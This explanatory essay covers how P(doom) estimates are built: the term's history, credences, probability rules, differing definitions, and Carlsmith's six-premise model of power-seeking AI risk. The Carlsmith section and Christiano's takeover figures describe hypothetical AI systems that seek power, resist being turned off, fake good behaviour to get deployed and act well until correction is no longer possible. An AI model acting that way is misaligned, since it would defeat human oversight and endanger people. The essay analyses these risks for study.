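# P(doom): how estimates of the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe are built

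## Where the term P(doom) comes from and what kind of probability it is

P(doom) is the probability a person assigns to artificial intelligence (AI) causing an existential catastrophe, meaning either human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The notation comes from mathematics, where P(X) stands for the probability of X. People who quote a P(doom) differ over the exact event, the date and the assumptions behind it, and their figures range from nearly 0% to nearly 100%. For over a decade, mostly AI researchers and the online communities around them used the term. A public exchange between two researchers in September 2026 brought it to a far larger audience.

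On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training language models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He wrote that both companies were racing towards AI that improves itself, and that the people building it "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" by the end of the decade. Coxon gave no percentage, but Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (the attempt to make AI systems pursue what their makers intend), endorsed his claim in a reply and added: "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* carries the text of both posts, including a qualification that many retellings omitted. Hubinger thought the risk from present models was low, and was worried about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, arising from systems that improve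 themselves.

Coxon's post drew over 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), and news outlets soon misreported the source and deadline of Hubinger's 10% estimate. L'Express, a French-language paper in Canada, credited it to Coxon. A summary at the top of L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* changed "within the next decade" to "this decade", which leaves about four years instead of ten.

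Axios compared Hubinger's 10% estimate to Boeing's head of safety announcing before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft had a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. The comparison is a fair measure of how much risk people tolerate. But a passenger would assume that Boeing's engineers had calculated their figure from counted flights and tested parts. Hubinger had no comparable data, which raises the question of what his 10% could mean.

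### Origin and spread

The first known use of the term "p(doom)" is probably in a comment that Tim Tyler, a programmer, posted on 25 May 2009 on LessWrong. LessWrong is the main forum of the rationalist community, whose members try to reason with explicit probabilities. Tyler, a sceptic, wondered why people had "so consistently overestimated" p(doom) and suspected they were seeking attention. He cited Al Gore, the Doomsday Clock and the astronomer Martin Rees, who had given a probability of 0.5 in his book *Our Final Century*, so by "doom" he meant the end of the world from any cause. The term took on the narrower sense of doom caused by AI later, as rationalists and AI researchers adopted it as shorthand.

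The term spread more widely after OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. That year Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, left Google and warned that AI was becoming dangerous. In December, Fast Company's *P(doom) is AI's latest apocalypse metric* described the term as a half-serious in-joke that had become a standard icebreaker in San Francisco. It quoted the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose, whom strangers at two technology events had asked for his P(doom).

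People's estimates of P(doom) have never converged. In April 2024 Yann LeCun, then at Meta, put his below 0.01% (TechRadar, *Top AI researcher says AI will end humanity*). Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now forecasts AI progress, said 70–80% in April 2025. In September 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Axios that he saw a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". Hinton called 10% "not unreasonable" in a recent BBC interview, but added that nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate (quoted in Harford, 2026, *The problem with P(doom)*). Eliezer Yudkowsky, who did more than anyone to bring the danger to rationalists' attention, puts his at over 95%, which is at least 9,500 times LeCun's.

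Some of that gap comes from people answering different questions, but surveys that ask everyone the same question still find a wide spread. When a 2023 survey asked AI researchers about extinction or similarly severe disempowerment within 100 years, the median answer was 5%, while a minority of very high answers pulled the mean up to 14.4%. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* reports a December 2024 survey in which a quarter of researchers answered 1% or less, half answered 10% or less, and a quarter answered 25% or more. The differences are larger still when people are grouped by outlook. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) cites a study in which the sceptical group's estimate was 0.1% and the concerned group's was 25%, a 250-fold difference.

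Harford describes a project, whose members include the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock, in which AI systems put the chance of AI killing roughly a billion people at under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050. Extinction would be a much larger catastrophe, so these forecasts suggest a much lower risk than Hubinger's estimate does.

### Degrees of belief

Many familiar risk figures are frequencies. In 1662 John Graunt, a London merchant, went through parish death records and found that about 36 of every 100 children born in the city died before their sixth birthday. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* uses his work to show that anyone with the same records could repeat the calculation. The yearly risk of dying in a road crash is also a frequency. HuffPost Greece's *Η Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη θα μας αφανίσει;* puts it at about 0.01%, dividing the more than a million deaths each year by a world population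 of some 8 billion. This figure is crude for any particular person. An insurer would improve it by looking only at drivers of the same age in the same city. Statisticians call the group chosen for such a count a reference class.

Tomorrow happens only once, so "a 30% chance of rain tomorrow" cannot be the share of tomorrows on which it rains. The number is supported by the record of the model that produced it. The model has produced thousands of forecasts, and anyone can check whether rain fell on about 30% of the days that were given a 30% chance. Forecasters call this match calibration. A good record is a reason to place some trust in the model's next forecast, even though that forecast concerns a single day.

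P(doom) can't be based on past frequencies, because AI has never wiped out humanity, and if it ever does, nobody will be left to record it. People have proposed substitute reference classes, such as animal extinctions, the industrial revolution or accidents with mass deaths. In *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, published in AI as Normal Technology, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject all of these because none bears on whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. They also point out that none of the published figures comes from a validated model.

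Every P(doom), including Hubinger's, is a credence, which is a person's degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a probability. Someone with a 10% credence in an event is as confident that it will happen as they would be of drawing the only red ball from a bag of ten without looking. People form credences about single events all the time. The Cosmos Institute gives the example of someone who thinks a meeting has a 50% chance of being a waste of time, based only on the agenda and the list of attendees, without consulting any record of past meetings.

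Two people with different information or judgement can hold different credences without either having made an arithmetic mistake. Unlike Graunt's 36 in 100, a credence can also change with a person's mood. Emmett Shear, who ran OpenAI for three days in November 2023, put his P(doom) at 5 percent on good days and 50 percent on bad ones, according to Fast Company.

Evidence can and should change a credence, so the number is not arbitrary, but its being a credence affects what a listener may infer from it. In Hegemon's *We're all going to die?*, a political scientist sees no harm in putting a percentage on AI catastrophe as long as everyone reads it as a level of confidence and not as lottery odds. The Cosmos Institute is more critical, and argues that a number carries no information about the world if no observation short of the outcome could correct it.

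Probability theory firmly requires only that credences be consistent with one another. Someone who holds certain credences about the steps leading to a catastrophe is therefore committed to a probability for the catastrophe itself, and nearly all serious estimates of P(doom) use this fact.

### Three rules for combining probabilities

If present models pose little risk and the danger lies in superintelligence, as Hubinger's post suggests, then his figure depends on whether superintelligence arrives within the decade and how likely catastrophe is if it does. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us* reports that Coxon made the same distinction, telling CNN that current models carry no risk of extinction. The probability of catastrophe if superintelligence arrives is a **conditional probability**, the probability of one thing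 given that another is true. The notation is P(B | A), read as "the probability of B given A".

Weather gives an easy case. Suppose that of 100 days 40 are cloudy, and that rain falls on 10 days, all of them cloudy. The probability of rain on a day picked at random is 10%. The probability of rain given cloud is 10 out of 40, or 25%. In symbols:

P(B | A) = P(A and B) / P(A)

The order matters. The probability of cloud given rain is 100%, because every rainy day was cloudy.

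Turning the formula round gives the **chain rule**:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A)

For cloud and rain, that is 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.10, which matches the count. Multiplying the overall probabilities of cloud and rain would give 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04, which is too low because rain is more likely when it is cloudy. Each probability after the first must be calculated given that the earlier events have happened. For three events, the rule is P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B), and it extends in the same way to any number of events.

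Weather probabilities can be calculated from records of past days, but there are no past AI catastrophes to count, so estimators judge the probability of each factor and multiply. To take invented numbers, suppose someone gives a 50% chance that a certain technology arrives and a 20% chance that it causes a disaster if it arrives. The probability that both happen is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10, or 10%. The other 90% consists of a 50% chance that the technology never arrives and a 40% chance that it arrives and causes no disaster.

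One person might think the technology has a 50% chance of arriving and a 20% chance of causing disaster if it does. A second person might put those chances at 20% and 50%. Both have a P(doom) of 10%, but if the technology arrives, the first person's rises to 20% and the second's to 50%, though neither has changed their mind about how dangerous the technology is. Two people can therefore give the same P(doom), disagree about both estimates behind it, and find this out only when the technology arrives. Nobody can work out the two estimates from their product, which is a good reason to ask for both.

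Some people who publish an estimate also explain part of how they reached it. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited researchers in AI, gave about 20% in July 2023. His inputs included a 50% chance that AI would reach human-level abilities within a decade, and a greater than 50% chance that AI would then turn against humanity at scale, or that people would use it to do so. If the second probability is conditional on AI reaching human-level abilities, multiplying the two gives more than 25%. That is higher than his overall estimate, so he must have included something else that lowered it, perhaps the chance that humanity would survive the attempt.

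The two-step example has a hidden assumption, namely that there can be no disaster of this kind unless the technology arrives. The **law of total probability** brings it into the open. One divides the future into cases that exclude each other and together cover every possibility, multiplies the probability of each case by the probability of disaster in that case, and adds up the results. With two cases:

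P(disaster) = P(arrives) × P(disaster | arrives) + P(does not arrive) × P(disaster | does not arrive)

If disaster is impossible without the technology, the sum is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.10, as before. If some weaker system has a 2% chance of causing the disaster anyway, the sum is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.11.

The estimate can also be split into finer cases. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the technology arrives early, while safety research is immature, with a 35% chance of disaster in that case, a 30% chance that it arrives late, with a 10% chance of disaster, and a 50% chance that it never arrives, with no chance of disaster. The total is 0.07 + 0.03 + 0 = 0.10. This is the same 10%, but the breakdown shows that most of it comes from early arrival. The cases must not overlap, or some futures are counted twice, and they must cover every possibility, or the total is too low.

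The same law shows where ignorance enters a credence. Lohn, who works at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, asks readers to imagine rolling a six-sided die after seeing only three of its faces, one with a star and two blank. The roll lands on a seen face half the time, and a third of the seen faces have a star, so they contribute 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6 to the probability of rolling a star. The unseen faces contribute q/2, where q is the share of them that have stars. The total is 1/6 + q/2, which is 1/6 if none of the unseen faces has a star and 4/6 if all of them do. Someone who assumes that the unseen faces resemble the seen ones gets 1/3, a reasonable credence that combines the randomness of the roll with a guess about the unseen faces. Lohn holds that ignorance outweighs randomness in AI risk, which would mean that most of any P(doom) comes from a guess like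 the one about q.

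## What counts as doom, by when, and on what assumptions

Everyone in Lohn's example agrees on what a star looks like, but people who quote a P(doom) don't agree on what counts as doom. Even one person can consistently hold several figures for different outcomes. One example is Paul Christiano, who co-invented the training method that made ChatGPT possible and later headed safety at the US government's main AI agency. In April 2023, after people misinterpreted a few numbers he had quoted on a podcast, he published a list of his probabilities for different bad outcomes.

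### One person, several figures

Christiano put the probability of an AI takeover at 22%. He used "takeover" to mean that AI systems govern the world and that people failed to build systems that share their values or care much about helping them. The 22% combines a 15% chance that humans build systems that take over and a 7% chance that the systems humans build don't take over themselves but later build smarter ones that do.

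He put the chance of most humans dying within ten years of powerful AI, meaning AI capable enough to make human labour obsolete, at 20%. Takeover accounted for 11 of those 20 points, and other causes, such as more destructive wars or terrorism, for 9. He put the chance of humanity irreversibly messing up its future within the same ten years at 46%. That total combined his 22% for takeover, the 9% for mass death without takeover, and 15% for other failures, such as a permanent dystopia or people driving themselves crazy.

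The three totals add up to 88%, but the sum means nothing, because the events overlap. The 11% for deaths in a takeover is already part of the 22%, and the 46% includes both of the smaller totals. Splitting his futures into cases that exclude each other removes the overlap:

| Case | Probability |
|---|---|
| AI takeover, and most people die within ten years | 11% |
| AI takeover, and most people survive the ten years | 11% |
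| No takeover, but most people die within ten years | 9% |
| No takeover, most people survive, but humanity ruins its future in another way | 15% |
| None of these | 54% |

The two takeover rows add up to 22%, the two rows with mass death to 20%, and the four bad rows to 46%. Bad futures in which most people are still alive ten years on account for 26 of those 46 percentage points. The table slightly simplifies Christiano's views, since a takeover could also come more than ten years after powerful AI, but he told a reader that almost all of the takeover risk fell within that period.

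Christiano's estimate could be reported as either 20% or 50%, depending on which outcome is counted. His figures for takeover and mass death both round to 20%, and his figure for a ruined future rounds to 50%. The Independent used 50% in a headline on 3 May 2023, whereas one reader of the post wrote that they had thought Christiano was closer to 20%. Christiano said that only the 15% had much to do with his day job, and he didn't recommend deferring even to that. He told readers to treat all the numbers as having half a significant figure.

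Comparing two figures from each person can also reveal a disagreement that isn't visible from one. In August 2025 Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, told the Doom Debates podcast that his P(doom) was about 12% and his probability of extinction by 2050 was at least 9%. Dividing 9 by 12 gives at least a 75% chance, on his estimates, that doom would take the form of extinction by 2050. The nearest figure for Christiano is 20 divided by 46, or 43%, and that is for most people dying, a weaker condition than extinction. The deadlines differ, so the comparison is rough. Still, Buterin thought doom much less likely than Christiano did, but was much more inclined to think that it would kill everyone.

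### The outcome

The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, separate four outcomes that people run together:

- **Extinction:** human life ends completely.
- **Near-extinction:** the human population falls drastically over thousands of years.
- **Loss of autonomy:** AI systems become so dominant that people can no longer make meaningful choices or control their own destiny.
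- **Loss of control:** AI systems hold political power over humanity, but may leave people a good deal of freedom in their personal lives.

Cappelen and colleagues count everything on this list as doom except loss of control on its own, which Christiano includes in his definition of takeover. If AI systems ran every government but left people free to work, marry and worship as they liked, that would count towards Christiano's 22% but would not be doom by Cappelen and colleagues' definition. Christiano accepted that a takeover might not be objectively terrible, but he counted it because humanity would have given up control over its destiny.

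A stricter definition of doom can only lower a given person's probability, since every extinction is also a case of most people dying, but most people could die without extinction. The mathematician Timothy Gowers uses the strictest definition in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), where "x-risk" means only extinction by AI. He estimates that if mathematicians could reduce the probability by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million, a thousandth of the world's population. This calculation depends on his definition, because if doom included losses of control in which nobody died, the same reduction might save far fewer lives, or none.

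The definition also affects what people should do about the danger. A contributor to *Taboo p(doom)*, a LessWrong discussion, imagines two people with the same P(doom). One expects AI to strip humans for their atoms, while the other expects a slow disempowerment in which nobody dies and everyone may live very well, but humanity loses almost all of its potential future value. Preventing these two outcomes plausibly takes different measures.

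People who define doom differently can also seem to disagree about the odds when they don't. In an example that a LessWrong commenter made up, Alice and Bob both think that AI will very probably disempower humanity, and neither is much worried that it will kill everyone. Alice counts disempowerment as doom and says her P(doom) is 90%. Bob takes "doom" to mean killing everyone and says 5%. Alice concludes that Bob thinks disempowerment is unlikely, when he actually puts it at 95% and accepts it for the sake of progress. They really disagree about whether progress justifies disempowerment, and comparing their P(doom) figures distracts them from that question.

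A definition of doom must also specify what it means for AI to cause a catastrophe. Christiano thought there was a good chance that AI would speed up technological change so much that something else killed people soon afterwards. He wouldn't call those deaths "from AI", though he doubted that most people would find the distinction comforting. Cappelen and colleagues raise the same problem with terrorism. If AI slightly strengthened an already very powerful group, which then destroyed humanity, one could reasonably name either the AI or the group as the cause.

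Some widely quoted figures are about much smaller events. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results of a study of 272 experts, and the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* is the public summary. In late 2025, the experts estimated how likely each of 24 risks was to cause catastrophic harm within five years. Harm was catastrophic if it exceeded, for example, a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, or if it was intangible but on the scale of a civilisation, such as a global collapse of democracy. A million deaths is about one person in 8,000, and $100 billion is about $12.50 for each person alive.

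The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of reaching that level, assuming nobody adds new safeguards. The highest average, 21.5%, was for AI systems with dangerous capabilities such as deception, weapons development and self-proliferation. Saeri and colleagues concede that the thresholds may not be equally severe, since permanent authoritarian rule might be closer to 100 million deaths than to one million. They also warn that small changes to the definitions could move some risks across the 10% line.

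The Indian broadcaster NDTV reported the study alongside Hinton's 10% estimate for AI killing all humans, potentially within a decade. It said the experts saw a 10% chance of catastrophic harm, which merges 24 separate probabilities into one. The chance that at least one of the 24 risks leads to catastrophe must be at least 21.5%, the figure for the most likely of them. Anyone who accepts Hinton's estimate must also give at least a 10% chance to a million deaths in the same decade, but an expert in the study could give 10% to a million deaths and almost nothing to extinction. As background, Saeri and colleagues cite a tournament whose forecasters put human extinction from AI at roughly 3%, but over the whole century rather than five years.

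### The date

The deadlines behind published figures run from a few years to thousands. Hubinger uses a decade, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith uses 2070, others use 2100, and Cappelen and colleagues consider the next few thousand years. In the LessWrong post *Stop talking about p(doom)* (2024), Isaac King notes that the podcaster Lex Fridman, who has put his P(doom) at 10%, apparently means the chance that AI ever kills us. If King is right, Fridman's 10% covers all future time, which makes it a much lower estimate than Hubinger's "more than 10%" within ten years.

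Converting one deadline into another takes an assumption about how the risk is spread over time. The simplest is that it stays constant. If the probability of doom is 10% in each decade that humanity reaches, then 90% of the probability is left after one decade, 90% of that (81%) after two, and so on. For a probability p per decade and n decades:

P(doom within n decades) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A constant 10% risk per decade from 2026 to 2100, or 7.4 decades, gives a total probability of 1 − 0.9^7.4, about 54%. Multiplying 10% by 7.4 would give 74%, which is too high because it still applies the full 10% to futures in which the catastrophe has already happened. Working backwards, a 10% probability of doom by 2100 implies a risk of about 1.4% per decade, if the risk is constant.

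| Deadline | If the risk is 10% per decade | If the risk is 10% by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| 2036 | 10% | 1.4% |
| 2070 | 37% | 6% |
| 2100 | 54% | 10% |
| 3026 | more than 99.9% | 76% |

The last row shows how much a horizon of thousands of years matters. If the risk per decade stays constant, even a small risk eventually makes doom almost certain.

There are good reasons to doubt that the rate is constant. Hubinger worries about superintelligence rather than today's models, so on his view most of the danger must come later in the decade. The risk could then fall again. Christiano placed almost all of the takeover risk within ten years of powerful AI. On a view like that, if humanity gets through that period, later decades may carry very little risk. In the extreme case, with no risk after 2036, a 10% risk by 2036 is still 10% by 2100.

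Other people expect most of the danger later. A commenter on King's Effective Altruism Forum post *Stop talking about p(doom)* describes people who think that current language models will never reach general human-level ability, but that whatever eventually does will be hard to align. They can give a low probability of doom before 2030 and a high one before 2100 without contradicting themselves.

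Uncertainty about the rate also changes the long-run figure. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that the risk is 20% per decade and that it is zero. Their probability for the first decade is still 10%, but their probability for 2100 is half of 1 − 0.8^7.4, or about 40%, instead of 54%. It is lower because each decade that humanity survives is evidence that the risk is zero. The only logical constraint is that the figure for 2100 can't be lower than the figure for 2036, so a 10% estimate for the next decade is compatible with anything from 10% to 100% by the end of the century.

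Christiano's ten-year period starts when powerful AI arrives, not on a fixed date. If powerful AI arrives in 2045, a catastrophe nine years later would fall within his deadline but after Buterin's. Comparing the two estimates would require Christiano's probabilities for when powerful AI will arrive, which his list doesn't include.

### The condition

Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, put the chance of smarter-than-human AI killing everyone at about 50% in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026). He wrote that he wasn't claiming precision and that people's actions over the next two to ten years would decide the outcome. According to Glavred, a Russian-language news site citing the Express, he had earlier put the risk between 10% and 90%, then decided that the honest thing was to take the middle.

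A reader could take Irving's sentence as an unconditional forecast, because it contains no "if". He has since given the figure as conditional on somebody creating superintelligence. The two readings give the same probability only if superintelligence is certain to arrive.

To convert the conditional figure into an unconditional one, a reader has to supply the missing probability. Suppose they accept Irving's 50% and give a 60% chance, an invented number, to someone creating superintelligence by 2040. Irving's outcome is death from superintelligence, so futures without superintelligence contribute nothing:

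P(doom) = 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.30

A reader who gives superintelligence a 20% chance of arriving by 2040 gets 10%, and one who gives it 95% gets 47.5%. All three agree with Irving about how dangerous superintelligence would be. Each result is the probability that superintelligence arrives by 2040 and kills everyone, possibly after 2040.

The other large assumption concerns what people do to prevent a catastrophe. Christiano told a reader that his 2023 figures already allowed for people doing their best. He told another reader that if nobody made any effort to avoid takeover, the chance of humans building AI that takes over would rise from 15% to about 50%. If nobody made any effort into the indefinite future, he put the probability of an eventual takeover at perhaps 80–90%. He also doubted that "no effort" was a coherent assumption, partly because it is hard to separate companies' voluntary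 precautions from regulation.

The reader who pressed him put the probability at over 95%, but assumed that whatever safeguards people try turn out to be insufficient. That assumption accounts for much of the figure, because the closer "insufficient" comes to meaning "failed to prevent the catastrophe", the closer the probability gets to 100% by definition.

Christiano returned to the subject in a series of lectures in 2026, which he and the podcast host Rob Wiblin published as *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*. He now saw a "high risk" of an AI takeover within three years. If people built AI as quickly and easily as they could, he thought the chance would be something like a coin flip. He hoped the real probability was much lower, because he didn't expect people to go as fast as possible. But he thought it would remain exceptionally high with realistic policies,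 and he gave no number for it. Wiblin's introduction first puts the risk at "perhaps as high as 50%" without significant extra precautions, but later in the same paragraph he talks of driving it "down from 50%" without repeating the condition.

The MIT study reports experts' estimates under two conditions. The MIT AI Risk Initiative defines "business as usual" as organisations and governments keeping their existing practices and adding no further safeguards against AI risks, and "pragmatic mitigations" as their making cost-effective efforts to address those risks. The experts put 18 of the 24 risks above 10% under business as usual and five under pragmatic mitigations, though all 24 stayed above 5%. The experts did not estimate how likely governments and companies were to make these efforts, so neither set of numbers is a forecast of what will happen.

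For anyone deciding whether to act, two conditional estimates, the risk with action and the risk without it, are more useful than a single forecast. Someone might think that unrestrained development would almost certainly end in catastrophe, but have a low P(doom) because they are confident that governments will see this and stop it. A minister who heard only the low number might conclude that there was nothing to stop, even though the number was low because it assumed governments would act. A commenter in *Yudkowsky on don't use p(doom)*, another LessWrong discussion, describes working with conditional risks all the time, such as the risk if AI systems do or don't start scheming against their overseers, or if the leading company is responsible and has a three-year lead.

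### King's case for dropping the term

King argues that people who want to reduce the risk should stop using "P(doom)". His first reason is that the term covers at least four different events, each of which leads to a different argument. Two people might disagree about whether language models can ever reach general human-level ability, whether an AI with that ability would quickly become superintelligent, or whether superintelligence would be hard to align. If they only exchange percentages, they may never find out which.

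He also points out that some people report the probability their own reasoning suggests, while others give their final probability after taking everything into account. In June 2024, for example, Hinton gave more than 50% as his independent impression and 10–20% as his all-things-considered view.

King also argues that P(doom) is a poor tool for persuasion. Most people find explicit probabilities strange, he says, and when someone uses a strange kind of number to support a strange claim, listeners reject both. Campaigners convinced the world of the dangers of nuclear war and climate change while keeping most of their probability estimates in academic settings. He also thinks that some people quote a high P(doom) to show they belong to a group, which corrupts honest discussion of the probabilities, and that opponents can dismiss everyone who uses the term as a "doomer".

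Stating the outcome, the date and the condition addresses the complaint about ambiguity, and King himself recommends much the same for conversations with people who understand probability. "A 10% chance that AI kills every human by 2036, allowing for the precautions I expect" is a claim that two people can usefully argue about. Some ambiguity always remains. Even Christiano's careful list left readers asking whether "most humans" meant more than half (it did) and whether he was treating mass death and extinction as the same thing (he was, roughly). But readers who can see a gap in a definition can ask about it, which Alice and Bob didn't know to do.

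A better definition doesn't address the complaints about persuasion, since a precise probability still sounds odd to people who dislike probabilities. It is hard to judge how much those complaints matter. King calls his post "complete speculation", informed by a lot of arguing on Twitter, and offers no evidence that audiences respond better to warnings without numbers. One commenter replied that changing the vocabulary wouldn't help much, because believing in a substantial chance of AI killing everyone marks a person out far more than using the term does.

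Dropping the number has a drawback too. "I'm worried about AI" is at least as vague as "my P(doom) is 50%", since someone at 2% or 90% could say it. In a debate between the physicist Max Tegmark and the policy analyst Dean Ball, Tegmark gave more than 90% and Ball less than 0.1%. Different definitions alone are unlikely to explain a gap that wide, so the audience learned something from the numbers even though neither was defined. Undefined numbers could still mislead in an odd case, because someone who expected AI to kill almost everybody but keep a few thousand people alive for study could truthfully put the probability of extinction near zero.

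### Questions to ask of a quoted figure

1. **What happens to people?** They might all die, mostly die, lose their freedom, or only lose political control. Check too whether the figure covers catastrophes that AI merely speeds up.
2. **By what date?** If the deadline is a number of years, find out whether they run from today or from the arrival of some future AI.
3. **Does the figure assume that someone builds superintelligence?** If so, multiply it by the probability of that happening before comparing it with an unconditional estimate.
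4. **What precautions does it assume?** The speaker may be imagining none, the ones they expect, or ones that fail.
5. **Does it cover AI as a whole or a single risk?** A figure for one risk is only a minimum for the total.
6. **Is it the speaker's own impression, or their view after weighing other people's opinions?** Averaging figures of the second kind counts some opinions twice.
7. **What were the exact words?** "More than 10%" sets a minimum, and a headline that prints "10%" has turned it into an estimate.

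## Carlsmith's six premises and the product of their probabilities

Few published estimates answer those questions as fully as the one in Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), which he wrote at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds research on AI safety. It remains the best-known decomposition of P(doom), an estimate split into smaller probabilities and then recombined. Carlsmith estimates the probability that, by 2070, AI systems seeking power over people will cause an existential catastrophe. He chose that date because he and many of his readers could expect to live to see whether the claims came true. He divides the route to catastrophe into six premises, gives each a conditional probability, and uses the chain rule to multiply them, which gives about 5%.

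Carlsmith asked readers to put very little weight on the numbers, and published them so that people who disagreed could say which premise they would change. More than thirty people have done so in response to requests from his employer, and their answers show where people disagree much better than the product of his six probabilities does.

### The systems the premises concern

The premises are about what Carlsmith calls APS systems, which are AI systems with advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness. A system has advanced capability if it outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, engineering, military strategy, hacking or persuasion. It does agentic planning if it uses a model of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. It has strategic awareness if that model represents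 with reasonable accuracy the effects of gaining or keeping power over people.

AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, plans its moves but has no model of anything beyond the board, so it lacks strategic awareness. GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020, could write a business plan on request, but that counts as agentic planning in Carlsmith's sense only if the system writes the plan to advance an objective of its own. As a rough test of strategic awareness, he suggests asking whether a system could work out, about as well as a person could, what would happen if it tried to stop people from turning it off, and use the answer in its plans.

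These conditions don't require human-level AI, let alone superintelligence. A system that beat everyone at hacking and persuasion but couldn't prove a theorem might qualify. Carlsmith chose weak conditions on purpose and warned that some systems that meet them might not be very threatening, even in large numbers. Weak conditions make it more likely that people will be able to build such systems and less likely that those systems could overpower humanity, so a stricter definition would change both probabilities.

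Carlsmith focuses on power because it helps with almost any objective. A capable planner with objectives its makers didn't intend may therefore have a reason to gain power and resist correction. An AI failure without power-seeking would be more like radioactive contamination, which is hard to clean up but doesn't try to spread. He finds it much harder to see why people would fail to contain such a failure before it threatened everyone.

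### The six probabilities

This table labels the premises with the short names Carlsmith later used. The last column gives the probability that each premise and all those above it are true.

| Premise | Probability, given the premises above it | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| **Timelines:** by 2070 it becomes possible and financially feasible to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| **Incentives:** there are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
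| **Alignment difficulty:** it is much harder to build APS systems that won't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that will, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| **High-impact failures:** some deployed systems seek power in misaligned ways and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| **Disempowerment:** the power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
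| **Catastrophe:** this loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Alignment difficulty and disempowerment lower the final product most because they have the lowest probabilities. Together they reduce it more than sixfold, while the other four premises together reduce it about threefold. The timelines premise takes 35 percentage points off the running total, more than any other premise, but only because it comes first. Changing the order would change how many points each premise removes, but not the final product.

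Carlsmith did little new forecasting of timelines, relying on his own judgement and on recent work by his colleagues, including a model by Ajeya Cotra that gave "transformative AI" by 2070 a probability of more than 65%. On Metaculus, a public forecasting site, the median date for the first artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at all kinds of tasks, was then 2038. He also cited a 2017 survey of AI experts that shows how unreliable such figures are. Depending on how the question was put, the median expert gave a probability of more than 30% or more than 50% to machines doing every task better and more cheaply than workers by 2066, but only 3% or 10% to the full automation of labour by then. Carlsmith could imagine going somewhat below 65%, but thought anything under 10% would be strangely confident.

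Carlsmith gives the incentives premise 80%, and he counts indirect incentives as well as direct demand for planning machines. If people want tables and the cheapest tables are made of flammable wood, he would say there are incentives to make flammable tables. Similarly, companies might want only useful software and find that the cheapest way to get it produces a planner. His main reason for the 80% is that planning seems useful for most of what people want done, from running an experiment to running a business. The other 20% reflects the chance that specialised systems will be enough. A company might automate its chief executive's planning with one system that proposes plans, another that predicts earnings and a third that judges whether a plan is legal. He grants that such a collection could itself count as an APS system, but he thinks people have a poor record of guessing which human abilities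 a machine will need for a task.

Carlsmith found the 40% for alignment difficulty the hardest number to think about. Building a system that would never seek power looked very difficult to him, because machine learning developers search for a system that scores well and don't directly control or understand its objectives. But the premise only concerns how a system behaves in the circumstances it actually meets, so a system that would seek power only in a situation that never arises counts as aligned. By that standard the problem might not be so hard, since training strongly against visible power-seeking could help a lot. For the premise to be true, misaligned systems must also look attractive to deploy. A system might fake good behaviour, but Carlsmith considered this a fairly specific scenario, because the system has to care about being released, stand to gain from it, and escape detection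 by developers who are looking for such deception. A company might also release a system it has doubts about because a competitor will otherwise release one first.

Assuming the earlier premises hold, Carlsmith puts the probability that someone deploys such systems and they cause high-impact failures at 65%. High-impact means more than a trillion dollars of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. He leaves 35% for the alternative mainly because smaller failures, or "warning shots", might alert people in time. The systems might also have limited abilities, and companies and governments have strong reasons to avoid disasters of that size.

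Carlsmith gives disempowerment only 40% because he thinks there is a very big difference between a trillion dollars of damage and the end of human control. Serious incidents could lead to recalls, new laws or an international ban. Nuclear accidents contributed to a decline in nuclear power in countries like the United States, and societies have largely avoided human cloning. But AI might improve too fast for anyone to learn from the early failures, and cautious developers might lose out to reckless ones. Misaligned systems might also behave well for a long time after release and seek power only once they no longer risked being corrected.

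Carlsmith gave 95% to the premise that humanity's disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe, though he said he hadn't thought about it much. Someone could reject this premise if they believed the AI systems would create a good future themselves, perhaps because all sufficiently intelligent minds arrive at the same values. He doubts this, because a system built to lose at chess wouldn't decide that it ought to win as it became more intelligent. He allows that sharing power with AI may eventually be right, but he wants people to choose it knowingly.

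Carlsmith also factored two broader doubts into his numbers, though only hazily. First, the whole scenario struck him as "a very specific way things could go", and he thinks detailed visions of the future are usually wrong. Second, most of the people he discussed AI risk with were friends and colleagues who already worried about it.

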